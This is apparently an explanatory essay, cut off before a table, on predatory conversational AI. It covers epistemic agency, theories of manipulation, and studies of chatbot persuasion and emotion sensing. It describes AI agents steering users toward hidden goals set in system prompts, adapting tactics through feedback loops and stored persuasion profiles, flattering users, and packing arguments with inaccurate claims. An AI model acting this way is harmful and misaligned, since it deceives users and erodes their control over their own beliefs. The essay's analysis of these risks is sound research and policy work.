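# Predatory conversational AI: the threat to human epistemic agency and the policy responses

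## What is epistemic agency, and when is a conversational AI predatory?

A conversational agent is an AI system that holds a dialogue with a person by text, by voice or through an animated face. Text chatbots are the most familiar kind. A conversational agent is predatory when somebody deploys it to steer users towards a goal that they cannot see or that works against their interests, such as a purchase, a political opinion or the disclosure of private data. The adjective goes back to *The Manipulation Problem*, in which Rosenberg (2023) warned, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, that consumers would "unwittingly engage in real-time dialog with predatory AI agents". He thought such agents endangered people's epistemic agency. Philosophers had argued over that term for years, and some doubt that it refers to anything.

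### Control over one's own beliefs

Schlosser, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, describes epistemic agency as the control that people may exercise over their beliefs. Coeckelbergh (2025) adopts that description in *AI and Epistemic Agency* and focuses on how people form and revise beliefs. Gunn and Lynch (2021), in *The Internet and Epistemic Agency*, describe it as the capacity to take responsibility for one's own beliefs and similar mental states, and for what one adds to the knowledge that other people rely on.

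*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow sense of epistemic agency from a broad one. In the narrow sense, people exercise it when they reflect on their own beliefs and question them. The broad sense also includes contributing to shared knowledge or changing how a community weighs evidence. A chatbot that talks one person into a bad loan mainly affects that person's agency in the narrow sense.

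An old objection holds that nobody has this control. Boespflug and Jackson review it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024). Doxastic voluntarism is the thesis that people can, at least sometimes, believe something at will. Its best-known opponent, William Alston, asked readers to imagine being offered $500 million to believe that the United States is still a British colony. He thought that even people who wanted the money could not make themselves believe it.

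He sorted control into grades. Anyone can picture a pink elephant just by deciding to, and can turn on a light almost as directly, provided the wiring works. Learning an instrument takes a long project that may fail. Then there is a looser influence, as when someone spends more time with relatives of different politics and so makes it likelier that their own views will shift. Alston denied that people have either of the immediate sorts of control over belief, and he doubted that the long project works reliably. He was more hopeful about the loose influence. (Richard Feldman found a small exception: you can make yourself believe that your office lights are off by going there and switching them off.)

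Other philosophers think the concept of belief itself rules out believing at will. Bernard Williams argued that to believe something is to take it as true, so a person who could believe things regardless of their truth might hold a belief that they also regarded as false. In Pamela Hieronymi's version of the argument, applied to Alston's bribe, the money is a reason to want the belief, but it has no bearing on whether the United States is a colony, which is the question a believer has to settle.

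In reply, the voluntarist Carl Ginet points to the juror who decides that the defendant is guilty, or the poker player who decides that her opponent is bluffing, when the evidence leaves room for either answer. Sharon Ryan, also a voluntarist, compares belief with action: a driver who could not bring herself to run over a mother and child for a million dollars still drives past them freely. Simion's *On Exercising Epistemic Agency* describes the dispute as one about how much control agency needs, with sceptics requiring the ability to decide what to believe and optimists requiring only the capacity to respond to reasons. Kornblith (2016), in *Epistemic Agency*, goes further than most sceptics and argues that Ernest Sosa could remove epistemic agency from his theory of knowledge without loss, even though Sosa gives it a central place there.

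The dispute is unresolved, but the concept of epistemic agency does not depend on its outcome. Hardly anyone denies that people control their beliefs indirectly, by doing research, weighing evidence and hearing out opposing opinions. They can also reflect on what they already know. Boespflug and Jackson give the example of someone who has read that the sea will rise 0.6 metres by 2100 and learned years ago that much of Tuvalu lies lower than that, but has never put the two facts together. Doing so takes reflection, which people can choose to do even if they cannot choose what they will conclude.

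Alston's view, if anything, strengthens the worry about chatbots. If people cannot refuse to believe what the evidence in front of them seems to show, then whoever selects that evidence has a lot of influence over what they believe, and people's main protection is the habit of looking elsewhere and thinking again.

### Claire and the cost of changing one's mind

Coeckelbergh borrows an example from the philosopher Patrick Bondy. Claire grew up in a racist environment and came to believe that white people like her are superior. Later she learns that no scientific evidence supports this. Coeckelbergh adds AI to her surroundings and asks how the AI could make it harder for her to drop the belief, or at least to stop relying on it when she decides how to treat people.

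Somebody may manipulate Claire directly. A political operator who wants to keep racist beliefs alive uses AI to profile her and target her with propaganda, perhaps mixed with enough fakery that she no longer knows what is true. She may also live in an epistemic bubble, C. Thi Nguyen's name for a social setting that lacks relevant voices, sometimes by accident. Search engines and social media feeds that favour what a person already agrees with help to produce these bubbles. Lastly, AI may make statistical knowledge the default. Claire looks for facts, finds a correlation between skin colour and success in her society with no explanation of its causes, and feels tempted to keep her old view. Only the propaganda is usually deliberate, but the other two influences can hold Claire back even while she is actively searching for a way out of her old view.

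Claire stays free to change her mind throughout, but Coeckelbergh claims that each of the three influences makes this harder. Keeping the belief takes little or no effort, while revising it takes more with each influence. He compares this to a supermarket that moves organic products to a prominent shelf but still lets shoppers buy anything else. Revising a belief is harder still when it is part of the story a person tells about who she is. He calls his position "medium voluntarist" because what people believe depends partly on what they want and partly on their circumstances.

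Claire is a thought experiment, so her case can't show how large these harms are, and Coeckelbergh had social media in mind more than chatbots. A chatbot could plausibly combine all three influences, since a single reply can select the evidence, omit dissenting views and present a correlation as an explanation. It could also make beliefs easier to revise. Claire might ask a chatbot for the best case against what she grew up with and have it within a minute. Gunn and Lynch similarly argue that the same use of the internet can undermine epistemic agency in some ways and increase it in others. Which effect a chatbot has on Claire will depend a good deal on what its operators want from her.

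### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt, fair or unfair, to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or degrades a person's capacity to reason. It counts deception as a form of manipulation but keeps coercion and nudging separate.

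Suppose a man asks a heating company's chatbot whether to repair his old boiler or buy a new one. The company persuades him rationally if the chatbot gives both prices and the likely savings on gas, and makes it plain that the company sells boilers. He will then buy only if the figures survive his scrutiny. The company deceives him if the chatbot says that nobody makes the spare parts any more, when they are still on sale. It manipulates him if every statement is true but the chatbot keeps mentioning his baby daughter and how cold a house gets on a January night, although a breakdown is unlikely. This makes him more afraid than the risk justifies. The company coerces him if it shuts his boiler down remotely until he places an order. It nudges him if it lists the new boiler first, with the repair option directly below.

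Philosophers dispute nearly all of these borders. Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the arguments. One dispute is over whether nudges are manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation if the surgeon cites a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Because the surgeon has to mention one figure first, some defenders of nudging conclude that choosing the more effective one cannot be manipulative. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but this hardly excuses a man who deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. The same reply applies to a chatbot, since a company can abuse the order of the options in an answer even though one of them must come first.

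Scholars also disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) say that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weak points in a person's decision-making in a way the person does not notice and could not easily notice. This definition fits much of what happens online, but it does not easily cover nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which most people call manipulative and which are hard to miss.

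Noggle's own theory, from 2025, is that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery leaves the target with a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced fear or guilt. Pressure gets the target to act against their better judgement, so this theory does include guilt trips and nagging. Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether pressure works that way. Another worry is that people often experience manipulation as a violation, which seems to be more than being led into error.

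Michael Klenk focuses on the influencer instead. In his view, manipulators are negligent because they choose a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. The man with the boiler is manipulated according to Noggle's theory, and very likely according to Klenk's. On the hidden-influence view, the answer depends on whether he could easily have noticed what the company was doing.

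Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will cover every case, and Cass Sunstein thinks lawmakers can manage with an approximate one. A workable definition is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. The definition needs "weakening" because, as Noggle points out, ordinary manipulators have nothing as powerful as the popular idea of hypnosis or subliminal advertising, which would bypass reason altogether.

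### What makes a conversational agent predatory

Manipulation concerns the method of influence, but judging whether a conversational agent is predatory requires asking who set its influence objective, whether the user can see it, and whose interest it serves. The influence objective is the belief, purchase or disclosure that the deployer wants the conversation to produce. In Rosenberg's account, a third party such as a corporate sponsor or a state sets this objective, and the agent pursues it by reading the user's reactions and adjusting as the conversation goes on.

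A health service that offers a chatbot to help people stop smoking also sets a goal for its users, but they know and share it. The heating company's chatbot is acceptable too, as long as customers can tell whose it is and the new boiler is a reasonable buy, because a seller can profit without harming the buyer. The chatbot becomes predatory if the company passes it off as an independent energy adviser or uses it, even openly, to sell credit to people who cannot repay.

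The definition covers secret goals even when they are good for the user. An apparently neutral health assistant with hidden instructions to talk people into a vaccination that would benefit them counts as predatory. Some readers will find the word too harsh here, but people who do not know that someone is trying to influence them have less reason to check what they read or seek another opinion, so they lose some of their indirect control over their beliefs even if they end up healthier. Susser and colleagues similarly regard the challenge to autonomy as a deeper harm than the economic one.

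A chatbot can be given a goal at two main points, during post-training and in the system prompt. Developers first train a model on very large collections of text, and often of images, video and code. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves in conversation. Marchal and colleagues summarise it as fine-tuning by supervised learning, where the model learns from examples, and by reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards. The rewards often come from a reward model, a second model trained to score possible replies, commonly on people's judgements of which reply is better. Replies that score highly become more likely, so a developer who scored replies by sales would tend to get a model that sells. Most businesses do no post-training. They take a finished model and write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives along with the conversation and that the user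 normally does not see. A business might use the prompt only to request short, polite answers, or it might name a product and tell the model to bring every conversation round to it. The chat window would look the same in both cases.

Akbulut and colleagues used system prompts in this way to give Google's Gemini 3 Pro covert goals in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Some prompts also told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. Others gave it only the covert goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. A deployer who used the second kind of prompt outside a supervised experiment would be running a predatory agent by the definition above, even if everything the agent said were accurate.

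Chatbots can also mislead people without anyone intending it. A model may state something false, or it may flatter users, a tendency known as sycophancy, because the people who rated its replies in training liked agreement. Such failures may damage a person's beliefs as badly as deliberate persuasion would. But because nobody chose an influence objective, a rule requiring deployers to disclose their objectives would not address these failures.

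Some cases fall in between. Noggle describes an algorithm that tests many versions of a digital platform and keeps whichever gets more people to buy, vote a certain way, or just stay. It could well settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation, since the algorithm may have no intentions and its designers may not have foreseen the tactics. One answer, in the spirit of Klenk, is that the designers are at fault if they took too little care to prevent it. It is often easier to decide whether the system is predatory, because the company chose the goal. If the company wanted sales and hid that from users, the system is predatory even if the tactics came as a surprise. The case is harder if the company asked only for longer conversations and got them because its chatbot made people feel guilty about leaving.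 The answer would then depend on whether the longer conversations benefited users, which the company may never have checked.

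## How could an agent steer a person through conversation?

A hidden goal benefits a deployer only if the agent can move the user towards it. In 2023, Rosenberg proposed a mechanism for this, which he called the AI Manipulation Problem. The agent tries to influence the user, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics to increase the effect, and repeats these steps throughout the conversation. He grants that this describes ordinary conversation, but worries that a sponsor can now use software to do it to a great many people, with tactics tailored to each. He compares influence campaigns on social media to buckshot fired at broad groups, and conversational agents to heat-seeking missiles.

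*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2025) applies the same four steps to smart glasses and headsets, whose cameras and microphones would give an agent far more to react to than typed messages would.

### The user as the controlled system

Both versions borrow from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a target by measuring and correcting it. Rosenberg's example is a home thermostat, each part of which has a counterpart in a persuasive conversation.

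| Part | Heated house | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference signal | The temperature the homeowner wants | The influence objective of a sponsor or state |
| Sensor | The thermometer | The user's replies, perhaps also a microphone or webcam, and the software that interprets them |
| Controller | The thermostat, which turns the heating up or down | The AI agent, which chooses what to say next |
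| Controlled system | The house | The user |

A chatbot could steer a person in much the same way that a thermostat controls a room's temperature. If the room is at 17 degrees and the homeowner wants 20, the thermostat turns the heating up. Suppose a heating company's chatbot is trying to sell a new boiler to a man with an old one. He writes that a new boiler is expensive, so the chatbot offers monthly instalments. His next message shows whether price was really the obstacle. If he replies that he distrusts new models, the chatbot stops mentioning instalments and talks about the guarantee.

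The comparison with a thermostat is imperfect because a thermostat can measure temperature directly, while the agent has to infer beliefs from what people say and do. A customer who writes "good point" may just be polite. Unlike a house, a person can also notice the pressure, argue back or leave.

A feedback loop does not prove bad intent. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经, in *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), reported on an AI tutor that adjusts its wording and pace to a learner's mood and its memory of earlier lessons. Good human teachers do the same. The tutor differs from a predatory agent in its reference signal, the target toward which the loop steers.

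Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* lists advertising already present in Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus, and notes that OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT. Advertising gives a company a reason to adopt an influence objective for the conversation, although placing an ad beside an answer does not in itself do so.

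In Rosenberg's most elaborate scenario, the user never speaks. He sits in a coffeehouse wearing AI-powered glasses. While he is looking elsewhere, the glasses add a lifelike couple to the next table, who chat about the car they have just bought. He is in the market for a car, and a sponsor has paid to reach him. The system tracks his gaze, pupils and posture, and when his attention drifts during the talk about the sound system, the couple move on to the engine. This scenario is much more speculative than the boiler chatbot because it relies on convincing images and an accurate reading of small bodily changes. Companies are at least building the devices. CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets* reported in September 2026 that Meta, Microsoft and others were developing AI wearables and speakers.

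### When does adapting pay?

An invented example shows what the loop adds. An agent has nine turns to raise a woman's agreement with a claim, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. It has three tactics and doesn't know at the start how well each works on her. Quoting an expert raises her agreement by 0.5 points per turn, giving figures raises it by 1, and telling a story about somebody like her raises it by 2.

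An agent that ignores her reactions and uses each tactic three times gains 3 × (0.5 + 1 + 2) = 10.5 points. An agent that adapts tries each tactic once, gaining 3.5 points, and then uses the one that worked best, the story, for the remaining six turns. Its total is 3.5 + 6 × 2 = 15.5 points, about 48% more.

The same tactics might move a man by 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2 points. The unadapted mix again yields 10.5 points, while adapting yields 3.5 + 6 × 1.2 = 10.7. In general, the benefit of adapting is the number of turns left after the trials multiplied by the gap between the best tactic's effect and the average effect. That gap is about 0.83 points for the woman and about 0.03 for the man, so adapting over six turns adds 5 points for her and 0.2 for him.

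The agent must also read the reactions correctly. If it tries all three tactics on the woman and then picks one at random, it averages 10.5 points, the same as the mix. If it wrongly chooses quoting experts, it gets 6.5. An agent that picks her best tactic half the time, and each of the other two a quarter of the time, averages 11.75 points, only a quarter of the possible improvement. Adapting therefore helps only when the tactics differ in effect and the agent can tell which one is working.

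Even then, live feedback may be unnecessary. If stories work best on nearly everybody, the deployer can learn that from an ordinary trial and have the agent tell stories from the first turn, which would move the woman by 18 points. Live feedback is most useful when people differ in what persuades them and the deployer can't predict the differences. The measured effects of personalisation give some indication of how much people differ.

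The example assumes that a single trial reveals exactly how well a tactic works. Real reactions vary with mood and wording, so an agent would need several trials to tell a good tactic from a lucky one, and these would quickly use up a nine-turn conversation. Statisticians call this trade-off between testing tactics and using the best one found so far the multi-armed bandit problem. The example also assumes that effects add up, but a sixth story in a row might bore the woman or make her suspicious.

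### Seven advantages over the user

Rosenberg's restatement lists seven asymmetries between an agent and the person talking to it. Almost none of them require new technology, but a company that could exploit them may not be doing so.

First, an agent could use its familiarity with the user. It may have data on the user's age, education, politics and favourite teams, while the user learns nothing reliable about the agent, whose apparent age and background are invented. Advertising platforms already hold such profiles, and several popular chatbots remember details from earlier chats. A car dealer with a good customer file also knows more about the buyer than the buyer knows about the dealer, so Rosenberg goes too far in saying that the relationship has no equivalent with human salespeople.

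Emotional asymmetry means that the agent can assess the user's feelings from words, voice and face, but the user can't assess the agent's, because its designers choose the expressions it shows. Designers of any talking avatar already have this control. Emotion sensing is also available. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* tells developers how to turn on "Affective Dialog", with which the model attempts to respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expressions, though the feature's availability doesn't show how well the sensing works.

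Continuity asymmetry means that the platform can record which tactics worked on a person and use them again, perhaps with a different voice and face, so that the user thinks they are meeting a stranger. Rosenberg, writing for the policy think tank CEPA, called these records "persuasion profiles". In the invented example, a profile from an earlier conversation would let the agent skip its trials and reach 18 points instead of 15.5. Storing a profile requires only a database, and chatbots with memory already store other facts about their users. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company also recorded what persuades those users.

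Any general-purpose chatbot has the information advantage today. It can produce more facts than a person could check during the conversation, and it can select the ones that favour its side. This matters most when the user decides on the spot, because someone who waits a day can look things up or ask a competitor's chatbot.

Rosenberg expects companies to create strategic asymmetry by training agents in sales, negotiation and psychology. As evidence that AI can be strategic, he cites DeepNash, a DeepMind system that learned to bluff human players at the board game Stratego in 2022. Bluffing at Stratego is weak evidence that an AI could talk somebody into a loan. But companies don't need a breakthrough, or even extra training, to make an agent attempt manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini which manipulative techniques to apply.

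The intelligence asymmetry between AI and people was partly a forecast. Rosenberg wrote that many researchers expected AI to surpass people on benchmarks of logical reasoning and multi-step planning within a few years, and it now does on many such tasks. That doesn't mean these models are equally far ahead at persuasion, which is a different skill.

Authority asymmetry arises when users believe that an agent knows best, whether or not it does, so nobody has to engineer it. People often defer to experts, and Rosenberg fears that they will stop thinking critically once an assistant is plainly cleverer than they are. Users come to trust an agent that gives sound advice for months, and a sponsor could later exploit that trust.

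### How well can AI read emotion?

Much of Rosenberg's case depends on AI sensing people's physical reactions. In 2023 he wrote that AI systems can detect facial micro-expressions too subtle for human observers, faint changes in complexion caused by blood flow, and small changes in the pupils. But detecting that a pupil has widened doesn't show why it did, since pupils also widen when a room gets darker.

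AI does best with written language. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies.

Models are much worse at recognizing emotion when it is in the voice. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that the models they tested relied mostly on the words. On recordings of neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken in different emotional tones, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right emotion 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, it was right 15.7% of the time, barely above the same chance level.

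A newer model did better, but mainly when the words themselves conveyed the emotion. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 in June 2026. On acted sentences written to express a particular emotion, it was right 87 to 91% of the time with the recording and transcript together, and 81 to 85% with the transcript alone. On lines from the television series *Friends*, it scored 54 to 58% with the recording and about 60% without it, so the recording did not help. Errors became more likely as the emotion in the voice diverged from the emotion in the words. This is a problem for a persuasive agent, which especially needs to read a customer correctly when voice and words conflict, such as when the customer says "great" in a flat voice. However, the model was given each line in isolation,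 whereas a chatbot can also use the rest of the conversation.

*Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) compared three Gemini models, since superseded, with human observers. From tone of voice, people identified only 45% of emotions and the models 36 to 47%. From body gestures, people identified 77% and the models 60 to 71%. The models did worst on negative gestures, where the best scored only 59%, and none ever recognised a person who was hurt. An agent with that weakness would tend to miss signs that its target was uncomfortable.

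Software that reads emotions from faces can be less reliable on photographs unlike those it was trained on. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, trained three leading networks on one collection of photographs at a time and tested them on others. Every network did worse overall on unfamiliar collections, and one network's score fell from 76% to 37%. The labels used to score such tests are also doubtful, because annotators assign them afterwards by looking at the photographs and can't be certain what the people in them felt.

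Critics question both the accuracy scores of these systems and the premise that faces reliably show emotion. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) reports accuracies of up to 96.8%, but notes that developers train face-reading systems on extreme, textbook expressions, which are rare in daily life and are not a reliable sign of emotion. According to *The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026), the software behind an art installation on emotion AI detects the curvature of muscles and labels it "happiness", on the assumption that everybody shows happiness in the same way. *EmoNet-Face* (2025), a benchmark with 40 categories of emotion, also acknowledges that human judgements vary widely and that a face alone gives limited information about emotion.

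In *AV-EMO-Reasoning* (2025), models that received both sound and video did not clearly outperform the better of the two channels alone, even though a camera could pick up cues that a microphone misses.

These findings weaken the coffeehouse example more than the boiler chatbot example. An agent can learn which tactic works without identifying the customer's emotions. It can track whether the customer asks about delivery dates, raises another objection or stops replying, all of which are visible in plain text. A company can also check who eventually bought. Better cameras might make this feedback loop faster or more sensitive, but it can work with text alone.

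### Don't salespeople do this already?

Rosenberg anticipates the objection that human salespeople also read emotions and adjust their tactics. He replies that AI will be far more perceptive, will learn over time which approaches work on each person, and will probably be trained in sales tactics and psychology.

The claim about perceptiveness looks weak for now, because Piterman and colleagues found that models were about as good as people at interpreting tone of voice and worse at interpreting gestures. Memory is a better argument. A platform can keep a record of every conversation, whereas a shop assistant forgets most customers. The platform can also hold millions of conversations at once, so a sponsor could reach far more people than by hiring staff, even if no single conversation were more persuasive than a good salesman's pitch.

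Another reply doesn't require the AI to be any better than a human at steering people. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, observes that people dealing with a used-car salesman know he wants to make a profit and can walk away. A chatbot that sounds like a trusted friend may give them no reason to walk away. This reply is good when the chatbot's aim of influencing the person is hidden, but weak when the chatbot openly sells boilers.

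Rosenberg has a stake in the subject. He founded Unanimous AI, where he is chief scientist, and holds more than 300 patents in AI and related fields. In June 2005 he filed a provisional patent application on conversational advertising. The full application, *Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising* (2006), sets out much of what he now warns against. In it, an automated agent promotes a product by talking with the user, and a camera can capture the user's smiles, frowns and gestures. The agent emphasises a car's air conditioning to somebody in Florida and its handling in snow to somebody in Canada. An elderly man from rural Texas hears a slow male voice with a Texas accent. If a user spends more time with a character that has a certain look, accent or "conversing strategy", the system can save that in the user's profile and use it more often in future, which is what Rosenberg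 called continuity asymmetry nearly two decades later.

The 2006 design gave users rewards such as free media for taking part, and one version let them leave the conversation. Rosenberg lists the application among the references of both papers. However, he has changed his mind about the business. In an essay on how society can withstand the effects of AI, Rosenberg (2026) wrote that it would be better to outlaw conversational advertising entirely.

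## How far can a conversation with an AI change what people believe?

Chatbots can change people's political opinions through text alone. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this, with 76,977 adults in the UK. The researchers instructed 19 language models to argue for political positions, 707 in all, on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and tax. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model about it. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

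A control group gave the same ratings without a persuasive conversation in between. The effect of a conversation is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, which excludes any change that would have happened anyway. It averaged 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with the position.

Conversation also persuaded people more than reading did. Participants who only read a 200-word argument by GPT-4o moved 6.1 points, and those who talked with the same model moved 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.60 points. Some of the difference may be due to length, since seven turns leave room for far more than 200 words.

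Larger models were modestly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.59 points. Post-training could add more. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are probably the same size. That gain is larger than the 3.19 points expected from a hundredfold increase in computation. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are thought to be much larger. Outsiders can't see what a company does in post-training, so they can infer little from a model's size about how persuasive it will be.

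### Facts, true and false

The system prompt also affected how persuasive the models were. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight versions, one of which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others added techniques such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's own moral values, or deep canvassing, which means drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing. The most effective prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, at least with these models.

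A likely reason is that people respond to the number of factual claims they hear. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when prompted to give facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. The researchers used a model with web access to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings of a sample closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the prompt asked for facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

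The falsehoods seem more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one of Meta's Llama models to use fabricated information, its share of false claims rose by about 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive.

Listeners rarely notice false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people after each conversation whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. So within a single conversation, a deployer gains little by lying, but its audience also gives it little reason to check its facts.

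To estimate what a determined operator could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model in their 2025 study to select the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, given the AI model, prompt, post-training and personal data used in each. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points if they had started out opposed. They contained 22.5 claims on average, and the researchers rated 30.0% of these inaccurate. Conversations in the average condition contained 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations therefore contained almost seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one in the average condition. The 15.9 points is the best that the researchers' methods achieved in early 2025, and other methods could exceed it.

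### How much does personal data add?

Rosenberg assumes that an agent becomes much more persuasive by adapting to each person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that came with these details and nine more, including age, education, party and trust in AI. They also gave the full set of details to a reward model that chose which replies to send. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to a baseline persuasive effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

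The small gain suggests that in political arguments most people respond about equally to every tactic, like the man in the nine-turn example. However, these experiments gave the models fairly basic personal details and no persuasion profile from earlier conversations.

The reward model comes closest to Rosenberg's feedback loop. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the AI generated at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. On two open Llama models, this added 2.32 points to a baseline persuasive effect of 7.3. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so an operator would not need a large company's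 resources or permission.

The same method added only 0.63 points when applied to models that companies had already post-trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves less variation for the reward model to select from.

It's hard to tell whether the reward model was adapting to individuals or picking arguments that work on most people. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim accounts for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The rest could come from better arguments, better timing or a better fit with what the person had just said.

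Other researchers have reported stronger results for tailoring. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites two of the best known. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) found that AI was good at fitting messages to people's psychological profiles. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that in debates, GPT-4 with access to personal data was more likely than human opponents to increase agreement.

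These findings may be compatible with a gain of 0.43 points. A comparison with human debaters measures the AI's general skill as well as the value of the data, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with and without the data. Matz tested written messages, which have to be composed without asking readers what they care about. A chatbot can ask, so it has less need of a profile. Sample size may also explain some of the difference, because small studies produce noisier estimates and the most striking estimates attract the most attention.

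The benefit of targeting may also depend on the issue. In an experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023), randomly chosen messages shifted opinions on a universal basic income about as much as optimised ones did, but only targeted messages clearly shifted opinions on an immigration policy.

### Voters, adverts and champion debaters

People may be more attached to a candidate than to an opinion on a policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland by having participants talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, the American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot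 moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. That is more than video adverts typically achieve. It is about a quarter of the shift that Hackenburg and colleagues found among people who initially opposed a policy position, though the two studies did not measure quite the same thing.

Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), a commentary on both studies, that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when a model is told to be truthful. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain (Nature Asia, 2025).

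*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with adverts more directly. An advert of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people in favour of cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the figures were 5.9 for an advert, estimated from an earlier experiment, and 13.6 for the chatbots. These numbers look larger than Hackenburg's partly because they measure the share of people who crossed into support, rather than average movement along a scale. The chatbots also had more time than the adverts, since a typical conversation lasted seven turns.

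In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

Matching a good human persuader is a harder test for an AI than matching an advert. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues (first circulated with Philipp Schoenegger as lead author), 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct answers. Most of them had a chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. The partner argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and the rules forbade looking anything up.

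Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders 59.9%. The difference was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). Some people would have picked the wrong answer anyway, so the wrong-answer rates overstate how often Claude and the humans deceived people. Claude's influence waned as the quiz went on, while the humans' did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they had seen how unreliable Claude was. People would take longer to notice that a predatory agent was unreliable if it misled them only about the one thing its sponsor cared about.

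Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the human persuaders in that study were ordinary participants. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and much stronger human persuaders. These were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell the people being persuaded whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table gives points on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to a non-political chat.

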